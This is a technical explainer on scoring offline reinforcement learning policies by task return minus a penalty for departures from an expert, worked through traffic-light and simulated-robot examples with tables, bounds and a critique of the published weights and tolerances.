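# Scoring deployed policies by task return minus a penalty for departing from expert behaviour

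## The deployment problem: a policy trained on records, a live environment and an expert

The online score grades an automated controller while it is in use. It adds up the reward the controller earns and subtracts a penalty for each action that differs from what an expert would have done. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Deploying Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* for controllers that learn from old records and then go into live use under supervision. The score belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards.

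Li and colleagues tried their method on two kinds of task, controlling traffic lights and teaching simulated robots to walk and run. Traffic lights are a good example for learning the vocabulary. In this example, a program sets the lights at a single junction while a traffic engineer watches from a control room.

### The vocabulary, at one junction

At each step the program receives a description of the junction, called the **state**. In Li and colleagues' version the state holds the number of vehicles queuing in each incoming lane and the current phase of the lights, such as green for west–east traffic. The program then selects the next phase, which is its **action**. Traffic moves, and the program receives a **reward**, a number that is higher when the queues are shorter. An **episode** is one run from start to finish, such as a morning's traffic, and the **return** is the sum of its rewards.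 A **policy** is the rule that gives an action for each state.

A single reward is a poor guide to whether an action was a good one. Switching to north–south green stops a stream of moving cars, which costs something now and pays off a minute later. Reinforcement learning deals with this through a value function, and the kind that matters here is the **Q-function**. Q(s, a) is the return to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

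$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

Here π is the policy and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. (Training usually works with this discounted sum, while the online score uses the plain one.) Nobody can read the Q-function off the junction, so the program has to estimate it, normally with a neural network. A common method, Q-learning, takes one observed step at a time: state s, action a, reward r, next state s′. It then moves the estimate of Q(s, a) towards

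$$r+\gamma\,\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

that is, towards the reward that actually came plus the discounted value of the best action available next. The second part of that target is itself an estimate from the same network, which will cause trouble shortly.

The lights have a short list of possible phases, so their actions are **discrete**. The program computes Q for each phase and takes the one with the highest value. A robot's motor command can be any number within a range, so its actions are **continuous**, and the program can't compute Q for every one. Methods for continuous actions therefore train a second network, the actor, to output an action to which the Q-function (called the critic here) gives a high value.

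### Learning from records only

Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, which at a real junction would mean testing half-trained policies on real drivers. Offline reinforcement learning avoids that. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as learning the best policy one can from a fixed set of recorded steps, with no further interaction during training. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the records, whether a human operator, an older program or a mixture. Offline learning is useful where live data are expensive, slow or risky to collect, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising as examples. In public transport, *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) uses GPS tracks, which bus agencies already collect, to train a policy for holding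 buses back.

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) uses "offline" more loosely, to mean that the policy is trained in a simulator and then stays fixed. Unlike records, which show only the results of actions that somebody took, a simulator can show the result of any action.

This gap can lead the policy to choose worse actions. Suppose the operator always gave west–east green when the west–east queue was long, so the records contain no other choice in that situation. Say the recorded phase has a value of 50, which the network estimates correctly, and three other phases each have a true value of 40. The network has no data on those three, so it extrapolates their values from other states and gets 25, 37 and 58. These estimates are correct on average, but the policy picks the phase with the highest estimate. It therefore chooses the phase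 estimated at 58, which is really worth 40, over the recorded phase, which is worth 50. The 58 also enters the training target for the previous state, and the error spreads backwards through the whole Q-function.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem "extrapolation error". In live training the error tends to correct itself, because the learner tries the overrated action, gets less reward than it predicted and lowers its estimate. A learner with only a fixed set of records can't try the action, so the error is never corrected. In one of their experiments on a simulated hopping robot, two learners used the same algorithm and trained on the same data at the same time, but only one generated the data by acting. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, a learner given a million steps from an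 already trained expert still failed to learn the task. It soon moved to actions that the expert never took, and its value estimates diverged.

More data does not reliably solve the problem either. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which the return rose and then collapsed as offline training continued, and enlarging the dataset did not generally prevent the collapse.

### Conservative Q-learning and its strength λ

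One widely used remedy is to make the Q-function pessimistic about actions that the records do not support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this by adding one term to the training objective. In simplified form, the network minimises

$$\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{records}}[Q(s,a)]\right)+\tfrac12\,(\text{error against the Q-learning target})^2$$

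over the recorded states s. The distribution μ concentrates on the actions to which the Q-function currently gives high values. Minimising the first expectation pushes those values down, and the minus sign before the second pushes the values of recorded actions up. For an action that is both highly rated and common in the records, the two pushes roughly cancel. An action with a high rating and no records behind it only gets the downward push. At the junction, the spurious 58 falls, the 50 rises, and with enough pressure the recorded phase comes out on top.

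The strength of that pressure is λ. (Kumar and colleagues call it α, but Li and colleagues call it λ and use α for something else.) At λ = 0 the method is ordinary Q-learning on fixed data. Kumar and colleagues prove that if λ is large enough, then with high probability the policy's estimated value does not exceed its true value. The guarantee covers the average over the actions the policy takes, so the estimates for individual actions may still be too high.

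They also prove that conservative Q-learning (CQL) amounts to maximising return as estimated from the records, minus a penalty for differing from the behaviour policy that produced them. The online score has a similar form, but its penalty applies in live use and measures distance from the expert, whereas CQL's applies during training and measures distance from the behaviour policy. The two penalties agree only to the extent that the expert produced the records. This was nearly the case in the traffic task of Li and colleagues, who collected 500,000 samples by running the expert policy with random actions mixed in at a rate of 0.2.

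Li and colleagues trained five policies for each task, each with a different value of λ, and ran every policy for 20 episodes. The table gives the average return and the average number of departures for the traffic lights and for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A departure is a step at which the policy's action differed from the expert's. The robot's actions are continuous, so only differences above a set tolerance count as departures.

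| λ | Traffic lights: return | Traffic lights: departures | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 835 | 1,641 | 8,731 | 559 |
| 1 | 908 | 320 | 8,732 | 131 |
| 5 | 906 | 457 | 8,292 | 59 |
| 10 | 913 | 270 | 8,076 | 49 |
| 100 | 918 | 262 | 7,328 | 104 |

For the traffic lights, adding a little conservatism removes four fifths of the departures from expert behaviour and raises the return. Further increases bring small gains, except that the result at λ = 5 goes against the trend. Each setting has only one trained policy, so this exception may be due to chance in training.

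The robot is a different story. Past λ = 1 its return falls steadily, and at λ = 100 the departures go up again too. A likely reason is that the robot's records came from the expert program's whole learning history, clumsy early attempts included, so a policy that stays very close to those records is not staying close to the finished expert. Too much conservatism is a known hazard in any case. *ACL-QL* (2024) looks for a moderate range between overestimated values and excessive caution, and Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, still treat over-pessimistic estimates as a problem to solve. (The λ in their title is a different quantity.)

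### Distribution shift

CQL addresses unfamiliar actions, but a deployed policy also encounters unfamiliar states because its actions affect which states come next. **Distribution shift** is the difference between the states in the training data and those the policy reaches when it acts.

Suppose the policy at the junction holds west–east green one step longer than the operator used to. This is trivial by itself, but it makes the north–south queue slightly longer than it normally was in the records. The policy's estimates are a little worse for queues of that length, so it errs again. Some minutes later the queue reaches back to the previous junction. The operator never let that happen, so the records contain nothing about how to clear such a queue, and the policy's output is close to a guess.

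Levine and colleagues quantify the effect using an earlier result about policies that learn by copying. If a policy learns from records with the correct action marked at every state, and errs with probability ε on states like those in the records, the best available bound on its expected number of mistakes over an episode of H steps grows with H²ε. This is because at each step the policy has a chance of about ε of moving to states unlike those in the records, and it may then go on making mistakes for the rest of the episode, up to H of them. If the policy could instead train on the states it reaches itself, again with the correct actions marked, the bound would grow only with Hε. For an error rate of 1% and an episode of 100 steps, Hε is one mistake and H²ε is 100, or a mistake at every step. Levine and colleagues offer these figures as a warning, though they are worst-case figures and concern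 copying rather than offline reinforcement learning proper.

CQL does not remove this problem. Kumar and colleagues note that training never requires evaluating the Q-function at an unrecorded state, so the shift in states does not harm training. The shift can still appear once the policy is live.

### What the engineer still lacks

So the engineer has a policy, or several, trained with reasonable care. Li and colleagues start from two problems that remain.

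The return leaves out things that the supervisor cares about. A policy could keep the total queue short by leaving one driver on a side street at red for ten minutes, or by changing the lights so often that drivers stop trusting them, and neither would affect the reward much. Policies with nearly equal returns may also differ widely in how often they depart from the expert. In HalfCheetah, the policies at λ = 0 and λ = 1 earn 8,731 and 8,732, but one departs from the expert 559 times in an episode of at most 1,000 steps and the other 131 times.

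Li and colleagues give two reasons against writing the missing concerns into the reward. Designing such terms takes a great deal of engineering work, and some preferences only become apparent in use. In their example of a self-driving car, some passengers put safety and comfort first and others want to arrive sooner. The first reason depends on how much work is involved, and a patient engineer with a short list of concerns might still do better to fix the reward. The second is harder to answer, because engineers can't write a preference into a training objective before anyone has expressed it.

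The other problem is that nobody knows beforehand how well a policy will perform live. In supervised learning, such as image labelling, one can test a program on data set aside from training. Records of the old operator's decisions cannot test a new policy this way, because the new policy will reach other states. Every number in the table above came from running the policies in the task, and Li and colleagues point out that such figures are not available during offline training. An engineer with five policies and only these records does not know which row of the table each policy belongs to. The bus-holding work has the same difficulty, because historical data provide no environment in which to try out policies with different settings. Off-policy evaluation methods estimate a policy's performance from another policy's data, but distribution shift affects them too.

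Li and colleagues propose using the human operator who, in many industrial settings, already watches the deployed policy and has a view on what it should have done. They treat that view as a second policy, the expert policy, and compare it with the deployed policy step by step during live use. The online score is the expected value of weighted return minus weighted departures from the expert policy.

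Li and colleagues used programs in place of a human operator in their experiments. For the traffic lights, the "human expert" is a program they trained for 100 iterations with double DQN, a form of Q-learning. For the robots, it is one trained for a million steps with soft actor-critic, a standard method for continuous actions. The live environments are also simulators, though the traffic simulator uses real data from Hangzhou, China. The reported "human disagreement" is therefore the number of steps at which one program's action differed from another's.

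## Writing the score: return minus a price for each unapproved action

For policies with a short list of possible actions, such as the program at the junction, Li and colleagues define the online score as

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha_1\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,\pi(s_t))\;-\;\alpha_2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{\pi(s_t)\neq\pi^{E}(s_t)\}\right]$$

The first sum is the return over an episode of at most T steps, where π(s_t) is the action that the policy π takes in state s_t. The symbol **1**{…} equals 1 when the condition in the braces holds and 0 when it doesn't, so the second sum is the number of departures from the expert policy π^E. Whoever builds the score chooses the positive weights α1 and α2. The E at the front is the average over all random events, such as when cars arrive. In practice, one estimates it with the mean over a number of episodes.

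Suppose the program at the junction makes five decisions and earns rewards of 4, 3, 5, 2 and 4. The engineer would have chosen a different phase at the second and fourth steps. With α1 = 1 and α2 = 1.5, the score for this episode is 1 × 18 − 1.5 × 2 = 15.

Both sums run over the states that the policy itself reaches. The program's choice at the second step goes ahead even though the engineer disagrees with it, so at the third step she decides what she would do at a junction which that choice has already changed. If she agrees with the program from then on, its bad decision counts as one departure, however long the effects last.

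Only the ratio of the two weights affects which policy comes out on top. Dividing the score by α1 gives

$$\frac{S}{\alpha_1}=\mathbb{E}[\text{return}]-c\,\mathbb{E}[\text{departures}],\qquad c=\frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_1}$$

The number c is the **exchange rate**, the amount of return subtracted for each departure. In the example it is 1.5. A departure that adds more than c to the return raises the score even though the engineer disagrees with it. A departure that lowers the return reduces the score by that loss plus c. The penalty is the same for every departure, whether the program holds a green light slightly too long or leaves a side street at red for ten minutes.

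For continuous actions the formula is the same, except that the second sum counts only differences above the tolerance.

### Asking the expert at every step

The return is easy to measure if the system already logs its rewards. Counting departures is more work, because the expert has to supply an action for every state the policy reaches, even though nobody will carry that action out. This takes one extra computation per step when the expert is a program, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues, but a human expert needs time for each answer.

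The HalfCheetah figures are based on five policies, each run for twenty episodes of 1,000 steps, which comes to 100,000 answers. *Look Before You Leap* (2021), a paper on training robots safely under human oversight, estimates the time such work takes by multiplying the time per label by the number of labels. It estimates that a very simple judgement, such as whether a move is about to end in an obstacle, takes about 0.1 seconds. At that speed, the 100,000 answers would take about 2.8 hours.

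That figure is for a yes-or-no judgement, though, and HalfCheetah's expert has to give six motor commands at once. The robot also makes 20 decisions per second of simulated time, so even an expert who answered in 0.1 seconds would need the simulation to run at half speed. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had the same problem with Atari games in *Trial without Error* (2017). A person watched every frame for the first 4.5 hours of training and blocked disastrous moves, and the researchers slowed the game down so that the person could keep up. Traffic at a real junction can't be slowed down in this way, although the decisions there are less frequent.

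People may also give worse answers when their answers have no effect. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) discuss this in *HG-DAgger* for DAgger, a training method that asks an expert for the right action at states the learner reaches. In one version of DAgger, the learner is always in control and the expert's action never takes effect, as the online score requires. Kelly and colleagues argue that people rely on feedback from the system they control and give worse answers without it. In their driving experiment, learning with DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner was in control more of the time. They suspect that worse answers from the human driver were the cause, but they did not test this separately. If they are right, some of the departures in a human-scored episode are from actions the person would never have taken if they had been in control.

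Some methods need less of an expert's time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for robots, describes systems that request help only in unfamiliar or risky states, and others that let the person decide when to take over. In *Easy-IIL* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), an automated assistant does most of the operating after a single human demonstration, and the person steps in only when the task is close to failure. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots and intervened when they judged that a robot was failing or making too little progress.

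These arrangements suit training, where one correction at a critical moment is worth more than many routine ones. In scoring, they change what is measured. A person who steps in only before a failure leaves all the smaller disagreements uncounted, and once she takes over, the robot visits the states her actions lead to instead of those the policy would have reached. Stepping in only occasionally doesn't necessarily save her time, either. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) measures an expert's effort by the number of steps she has to monitor, which is every step of training if she decides when to step in.

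Asking the expert about a random tenth of the steps saves time and still gives an unbiased estimate of the number of departures, which is ten times the number of disagreements found. Twenty episodes would need about 2,000 answers instead of 20,000. For the HalfCheetah policy at λ = 1, which departs 131 times per episode, the sampling would add a standard error of about 8 to the average. This is precise enough to tell 131 departures from 59, but hardly enough to tell 59 from 49.

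### Five running robots

Li and colleagues number their policies Model 1 to Model 5 in order of λ, which sets how conservative training is. For HalfCheetah they set α1 = 1/8500 and α2 = 1/1000. For example, Model 3 has a return of 8,292 and 59 departures, so its score is 8,292/8,500 − 59/1,000 = 0.976 − 0.059 = 0.92. The last column of the table gives the same comparison in units of return.

| Policy | Return ÷ 8,500 | Departures ÷ 1,000 | Score | Return − 8.5 × departures |
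|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (λ = 0) | 1.027 | 0.559 | 0.47 | 3,979.5 |
| Model 2 (λ = 1) | 1.027 | 0.131 | 0.90 | 7,618.5 |
| Model 3 (λ = 5) | 0.976 | 0.059 | 0.92 | 7,790.5 |
| Model 4 (λ = 10) | 0.950 | 0.049 | 0.90 | 7,659.5 |
| Model 5 (λ = 100) | 0.862 | 0.104 | 0.76 | 6,444.0 |

Each departure counts the same as losing 8,500/1,000, or 8.5, units of return. According to Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah*, the documentation of the simulated task, the reward at each 0.05-second step is the robot's forward speed minus a small penalty for large motor commands, so 8.5 units correspond to about 0.43 metres of running. Model 3 runs roughly 22 metres less than Model 2 in a 50-second episode, but it scores higher because it avoids 72 departures, which are equivalent to 31 metres at 0.43 metres each.

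Li and colleagues explain the weights behind the 0.43 metres only by writing that they scaled the reward and penalty appropriately. The weights appear to normalise the two terms. The 8,500 is close to the best return on the task and the 1,000 is the maximum number of steps, so the score is roughly the share of a good return that the policy achieves, minus the share of steps at which it departs from the expert. The weights for the other two robots, Hopper and Walker2d, follow the same pattern. α1 is 1/3500 for Hopper and 1/4000 for Walker2d, where the best returns are 3,450 and 4,106, and α2 is again 1/1000.

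This normalisation puts both terms on a scale of about 0 to 1, which makes the scores easy to read. It also sets the weight of a departure relative to return, though nobody chose that weight. A good return divided by the number of steps is the average reward per step, so each departure lowers the score by about as much as one good step raises it. If the robot ran twice as fast, the same normalisation would double the penalty for a departure, measured in reward, although the expert would have no more reason to object.

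It is therefore worth finding out how far the choice of policy depends on the exchange rate. Two policies with returns R and R′ and departures D and D′ have equal scores when R − cD = R′ − cD′, that is, when

$$c=\frac{R-R'}{D-D'}$$

For Models 2 and 3 this gives (8,732 − 8,292)/(131 − 59) = 440/72, or about 6.1. For Models 3 and 4 it gives (8,292 − 8,076)/(59 − 49) = 216/10, or 21.6. Model 1 never wins at any price, because Model 2 has a slightly higher return and 428 fewer departures. Model 5 never wins either, since Model 4 is better on both counts. That leaves three ranges:

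| Price of one departure, in return | In metres of running | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6.1 | Below 0.31 | Model 2 |
| 6.1 to 21.6 | 0.31 to 1.08 | Model 3 |
| Above 21.6 | Above 1.08 | Model 4 |

To set the penalty, the builder of the score only needs to know roughly whether avoiding one disagreement with the expert is worth 20 centimetres of running, half a metre, or two metres. An operator can answer that question more easily than they can give a value for α2.

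The boundary at 21.6 is less certain than the one at 6.1 because it depends on a difference of only ten departures per episode. If a longer test found a difference of five, with the returns unchanged, the boundary would move to 43. A difference of fifteen would move it to 14. Changing the gap between Models 2 and 3 by five departures in either direction would move their boundary only to 5.7 or 6.6. Li and colleagues average over 20 episodes and give no error margins, so a builder considering a penalty near 20 per departure would have good reason to run more episodes before choosing a model.

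### What the penalty can guarantee

The penalty was meant to protect things the reward leaves out. Counting disagreements with an expert seems an indirect way to do that, and Li and colleagues don't prove that it works. But a guarantee follows from an older result, and it shows how large the penalty for each disagreement would have to be.

Start with the return alone. Write J(π) for the expected return of the policy and J(π^E) for that of the expert. Write Q^E_t(s, a) for the total reward from step t to the end of the episode if someone takes action a in state s and the expert makes every decision afterwards. Then

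$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim\pi}\left[Q^E_t(s_t,\pi^E(s_t))-Q^E_t(s_t,\pi(s_t))\right]$$

where the states s_t are those that π reaches. This is the performance difference lemma. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for discounted rewards, and *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025) states it in the undiscounted form that the online score needs.

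We can see why this holds by comparing four ways of running the junction in a three-step episode. The program makes none, the first, the first two, or all three of the decisions, and the engineer makes the rest. Each arrangement differs from the one before it in who makes a single decision. In both, the program makes any earlier decisions and the engineer makes any later ones. The difference in their expected returns is therefore one term of the sum above. Adding the three differences to the engineer's expected return gives the program's.

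When the policy takes the expert's action, its term in the sum is zero. When it takes another action, let u be the most that this single departure can cost, given that the expert acts from then on. The sum then cannot exceed u times the number of departures:

$$J(\pi^E)-J(\pi)\le u\cdot\mathbb{E}[\text{departures}]$$

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), which introduced DAgger, proves the same bound with costs in place of rewards. The right-hand side there is uTε, where ε is the share of steps at which the learner departs from the expert, so Tε is the expected number of departures. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) uses a bound of the same form and calls the condition on u "recoverability".

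The name fits because u depends on how well the expert can repair a mistake. If the program gives the wrong phase once, u is small when the engineer could clear the extra queue within three changes of the lights, and very large when the mistake can block the next junction for the rest of the morning. Ross and colleagues point out that in the worst case u grows in proportion to the length of the episode. The bound on lost return then grows with the square of that length, as it does for policies that learn by copying records. The bound stays small if the expert can return to its usual states within a few steps.

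Now apply this to the value that the reward omits. Let R(π) be the expected return and M(π) the expected missing value in the same units, such as fairness to drivers on the side street. The true value of the policy is V(π) = R(π) + M(π). The lemma holds for anything that adds up over the steps of an episode, so it holds for M as well. If D(π) is the expected number of departures and u now stands for the most *missing* value that one departure can destroy, then

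$$M(\pi)\ge M(\pi^E)-u\,D(\pi)$$

Adding the return to both sides gives V(π) ≥ R(π) − uD(π) + M(π^E). If the exchange rate c is at least u, replacing u by c can only lower the right-hand side, and so

$$V(\pi)\;\ge\;R(\pi)-c\,D(\pi)+M(\pi^E)\;=\;\frac{S(\pi)}{\alpha_1}+M(\pi^E)$$

The last term depends only on the expert, so it is the same for every candidate policy. If the exchange rate is high enough, the score is therefore a lower bound on true value, up to rescaling and an added constant. The policy with the highest score is the one with the highest guaranteed minimum value.

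This result is useful because nobody has to write down M. The engineer's decisions already reflect her concern for the side street, so a policy that rarely departs from them can't lose much of the protection they give that street.

The guarantee has limits. A policy with a lower minimum may still be better, because its departures may be harmless or even improve on what the expert would have done. The constant M(π^E) depends on how well the expert acts, so if the engineer neglects the side street, a policy that copies her perfectly will neglect it too. With continuous actions, differences within the tolerance aren't counted and may cause further losses. Someone also has to estimate u, the worst damage one action can do to a value that nobody has measured.

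### Is 8.5 enough?

HalfCheetah is a good test of that last requirement. Suppose one wrong command flips the robot onto its back and even the expert can't get it up again. The simulated task doesn't end an episode after a fall, so the robot lies there and collects almost no reward for the remaining steps. A flip halfway through the episode lowers the return by about 4,300. The score needs no penalty for this loss because its first sum already includes it.

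The penalty for each unapproved action has to cover harm that the reward omits, such as a broken leg or an injury to a bystander. If the owner values a repair at 5,000 units, a little over half of a good episode, then u is at least 5,000, and a penalty of 8.5 is too low by a factor of nearly 600. With a penalty of 8.5, the score is a guaranteed minimum only if no single departure can do more unmeasured damage than 0.43 metres of running is worth, which might be true of a stumble but isn't true of a fall.

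Raising the penalty to 5,000 restores the guarantee, but the guaranteed minimum is too low to be useful. Model 4 scores highest, as it does at any penalty above 21.6, and its guaranteed minimum is 8,076 − 49 × 5,000, or about −237,000, plus the constant. The bound is this low because it has to allow for each of the 49 departures in an episode breaking a leg.

A builder could give up the guarantee and set the penalty to the average damage per departure instead. If one departure in 500 breaks a leg and the rest do no harm, the average is 10 units. That is close to 8.5, and Model 3 still scores best. But this only works if the departures of all five policies are equally dangerous on average, and there is no reason to expect that. The counts don't measure danger. Model 4's 49 departures could all come when the robot is about to lose its balance, while most of Model 2's 131 could be small differences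 in mid-stride, or the reverse could be true.

Penalizing each departure works well where the worst mistake does little more harm than the typical one. Where a single action can do serious harm, the builder needs some way to stop that action, most obviously a firm limit or an override. An experiment by Saunders and colleagues suggests the same. They trained an agent on Pong with a penalty for disastrous moves that exceeded anything it could earn in an episode, without blocking the moves. Disasters became rare, though they never stopped, because the agent kept forgetting how bad they were and had to cause new ones to relearn it. A policy that no longer learns can't forget in this way, but the online score still penalizes an action only after the policy has taken it, however large the penalty.

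### The hopper that falls over

The count of departures also goes wrong when episodes differ in length. Hopper is a simulated robot with one leg, and Li and colleagues report these results for it:

| Hopper policy | Return | Departures | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (λ = 0) | 39 | 22 | 0.00 |
| Model 2 (λ = 1) | 3,450 | 266 | 0.72 |
| Model 3 (λ = 5) | 3,387 | 193 | 0.77 |
| Model 4 (λ = 10) | 3,309 | 299 | 0.65 |
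| Model 5 (λ = 100) | 3,312 | 303 | 0.64 |

Model 1 has by far the fewest departures but almost no return, probably because its episodes end early. According to Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the documentation for this task, an episode ends as soon as the robot falls or leans too far, unlike in HalfCheetah. Until then, the reward for each step is 1 plus the robot's forward speed, minus a tiny penalty for large commands. Unless the robot was moving backwards, a return of 39 means that it stayed up for at most about 39 steps, or a third of a second at 0.008 seconds per step.

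Li and colleagues don't report episode lengths, so this is an inference. If it is right, Model 1 departed from the expert on at least 56% of its steps (22 of at most 39). Model 3 departed on 19% if it lasted the full 1,000 steps. Model 1 therefore probably has the highest rate of departures, even though it has the lowest count.

At this task's penalty of 3.5 per unapproved action, Model 1 still ranks last because its return is so low. It overtakes Model 3 when the penalty reaches (3,387 − 39)/(193 − 22), or about 19.6, and beats every other policy from there on. Model 1's robot falls over immediately, but a builder who raised the penalty to 20 out of caution would choose it.

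Other researchers often report rates. Kelly and colleagues give collisions and road departures per metre driven. Saunders and colleagues report that human oversight cut deaths in the game Road Runner from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* gives the amount of expert data both as a count and as a share of all the data.

Rates per step can also mislead. Suppose the program at the junction starts deciding every second instead of every ten seconds. Most of the extra decisions keep the current phase, as the engineer would, so the rate of departures falls although nothing at the junction has changed. A rate per metre or per vehicle served avoids this because it relates departures to the work the policy has done. For a task like Hopper, the count itself can also be fixed by treating every step lost to a fall as a departure.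 Model 1 would then have about 980 departures per episode, and no penalty per departure would give it the highest score.

### One traffic policy with two scores

The reported scores for the traffic-light task don't match the stated weights. Li and colleagues give the weights as α1 = 1/1000 and α2 = 1/1800. Model 3 has a return of 906 and 457 departures, so its score should be 0.906 − 0.254 = 0.65. Their table of the five trained policies lists 0.68, and their table on retraining lists 0.45 for a policy with the same return and number of departures.

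Working backwards from the published numbers suggests what happened:

| Traffic policy | Return | Departures | Published score | With α2 = 1/1800 | With α2 = 1/2000 | With α2 = 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 835 | 1,641 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.01 | −0.81 |
| Model 2 | 908 | 320 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Model 3 | 906 | 457 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Model 4 | 913 | 270 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
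| Model 5 | 918 | 262 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Before retraining | 906 | 457 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| After retraining | 928 | 147 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

All five scores in the table of trained policies fit α2 = 1/2000. The two scores in the retraining table fit 1/1000, one exactly and the other to within 0.01. None of the seven fits the value stated in the text. The simplest explanation is that the weight changed between experiments and the text still gives a third value. Li and colleagues posted only one version of the preprint, in March 2023, so no later version corrects the tables.

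The error doesn't change the ranking within the table of trained policies, but it makes comparisons between tables misleading. From Model 1 to 3, 2, 4 and 5, the return rises and the number of departures falls at every step, so any positive weights produce the same order. The policy that Li and colleagues reach by selecting among the five has a return of 916, 270 departures and a score of 0.78. The retrained policy scores 0.77, so selection appears slightly better. But the retrained policy has a higher return and 123 fewer departures, so it is better under any positive weights. The change of weight also inflates the benefit of retraining. The published scores rise by 0.32, whereas the stated weights would give a rise of 0.19.

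The HalfCheetah results contain a smaller error. Model 3 scores 0.92 in the table of trained policies but 0.90 in the comparison of selection methods, although its return and departures are the same in both. The comparison uses Model 3 as the "oracle", the best choice possible with full knowledge, yet the selection algorithm appears to beat it with 0.91. The stated weights give Model 3 a score of 0.92, so the oracle scores higher than the algorithm.

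Readers can find these errors only because Li and colleagues published the return and the number of departures next to every score. Anyone who reports an online score should do the same, and should add the two weights and the average episode length. A reader who thinks a departure should subtract 20 units instead of 8.5 can then recalculate the ranking, and can see when a policy has few departures because it fell over.

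## Deciding when an action departs from the expert's

Departures are easy to identify at the junction, where the program either chooses the same phase as the engineer or doesn't. They are harder to identify for a running robot, because its motor commands are decimal numbers and two separately trained networks almost never output exactly the same ones. If the expert sends 0.4132 to the knee and the policy sends 0.4129, the robot moves in practically the same way, but an exact comparison counts a departure.

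With exact matching, every HalfCheetah policy would have about 1,000 departures per episode. All five scores would include the same penalty of 1, so only the return would affect the ranking. The Hopper ranking would be worse, because Model 1 probably falls within 39 steps and so would have few departures. It would score about −0.03 and rank just above Models 3, 4 and 5, assuming those three last the whole episode.

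### A radius of 0.3

Li and colleagues call exact matching "too restrictive" for continuous actions and count a departure only when

$$\left\|\pi(s_t)-\pi^{E}(s_t)\right\|^2>\tau,\qquad \tau=0.09$$

The left-hand side is the squared distance between the two actions, which is the sum of the squared differences at each joint. Since τ limits the squared distance, the distance can be as large as √0.09, or 0.3. Each motor command in these tasks ranges from −1 to 1.

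If the policy differs from the expert by 0.13 at every joint, the step counts as a departure on HalfCheetah but not on Hopper. HalfCheetah has six joints, so the squared distance is 6 × 0.0169, or about 0.10. Hopper has three, so the squared distance is only 0.05. For a robot with n joints, the rule allows a root-mean-square error of √(τ/n) per joint. This is 0.12 for HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which also has six joints, and 0.17 for Hopper.

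The difference is larger than it looks from those two numbers. If the expert's commands are well inside the permitted range, a policy picking commands at random would agree with the expert about once in 70 steps on Hopper and once in 17,000 steps on HalfCheetah. Li and colleagues use the same τ for all three robots and don't explain the choice. To be as strict per joint on Hopper as on the other two, they would have needed a τ of 0.045. Their departure counts can therefore be used to compare policies on one robot, but not to tell whether the hopper or the walker follows its expert more closely.

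The rule also treats all joints alike. It lets a policy differ from the expert by the full 0.3 in a single joint, whether that joint is a thigh or a foot. A builder who knows that some joints matter more can divide each joint's difference by a tolerance chosen for that joint before squaring. All of these tolerances should be at least as large as the variation in a human expert's own answers, or some of that variation will count as departures.

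### Four ways to penalise a deviation

A tolerance fixes where the penalty starts, but the builder also has to decide how the penalty grows. Let x be the distance from the expert's action divided by the tolerance of 0.3, so that x = 1 at the edge. The table compares four penalties at a distance just inside the edge, a distance just outside it, and a distance of 2.0, which occurs when the policy drives a single joint fully backwards and the expert would drive it fully forwards.

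| Penalty | Formula | Distance 0.29 | Distance 0.31 | Distance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 if x > 1, otherwise 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(x − 1, 0) | 0 | 0.03 | 5.67 |
| Squared distance | x² | 0.93 | 1.07 | 44.4 |
| Exponential decay | 1 − 0.1^max(x − 1, 0) | 0 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

Li and colleagues use the step function, which lets a policy stay 0.29 away from the expert for a whole episode without any penalty. Once a policy crosses the threshold, the penalty is the same however far it deviates.

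The hinge removes that second weakness because its penalty keeps growing with distance, but it barely penalises deviations just beyond the edge. The squared distance penalises every deviation, though one deviation of 2.0 adds as much penalty as 48 deviations of 0.29. With exponential decay, the edge is soft and the penalty levels off. The penalty reaches 0.9 at twice the tolerance, so increasing the distance from 0.6 to 2.0 adds only 0.1.

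The choice of rule for deciding when an action departs from the expert's can reverse a ranking of policies. Suppose three policies have equal returns. The first is always 0.29 away from the expert, the second is 0.31 away on 100 steps, and the third is 2.0 away on 20 steps. The second and third match the expert on all other steps.

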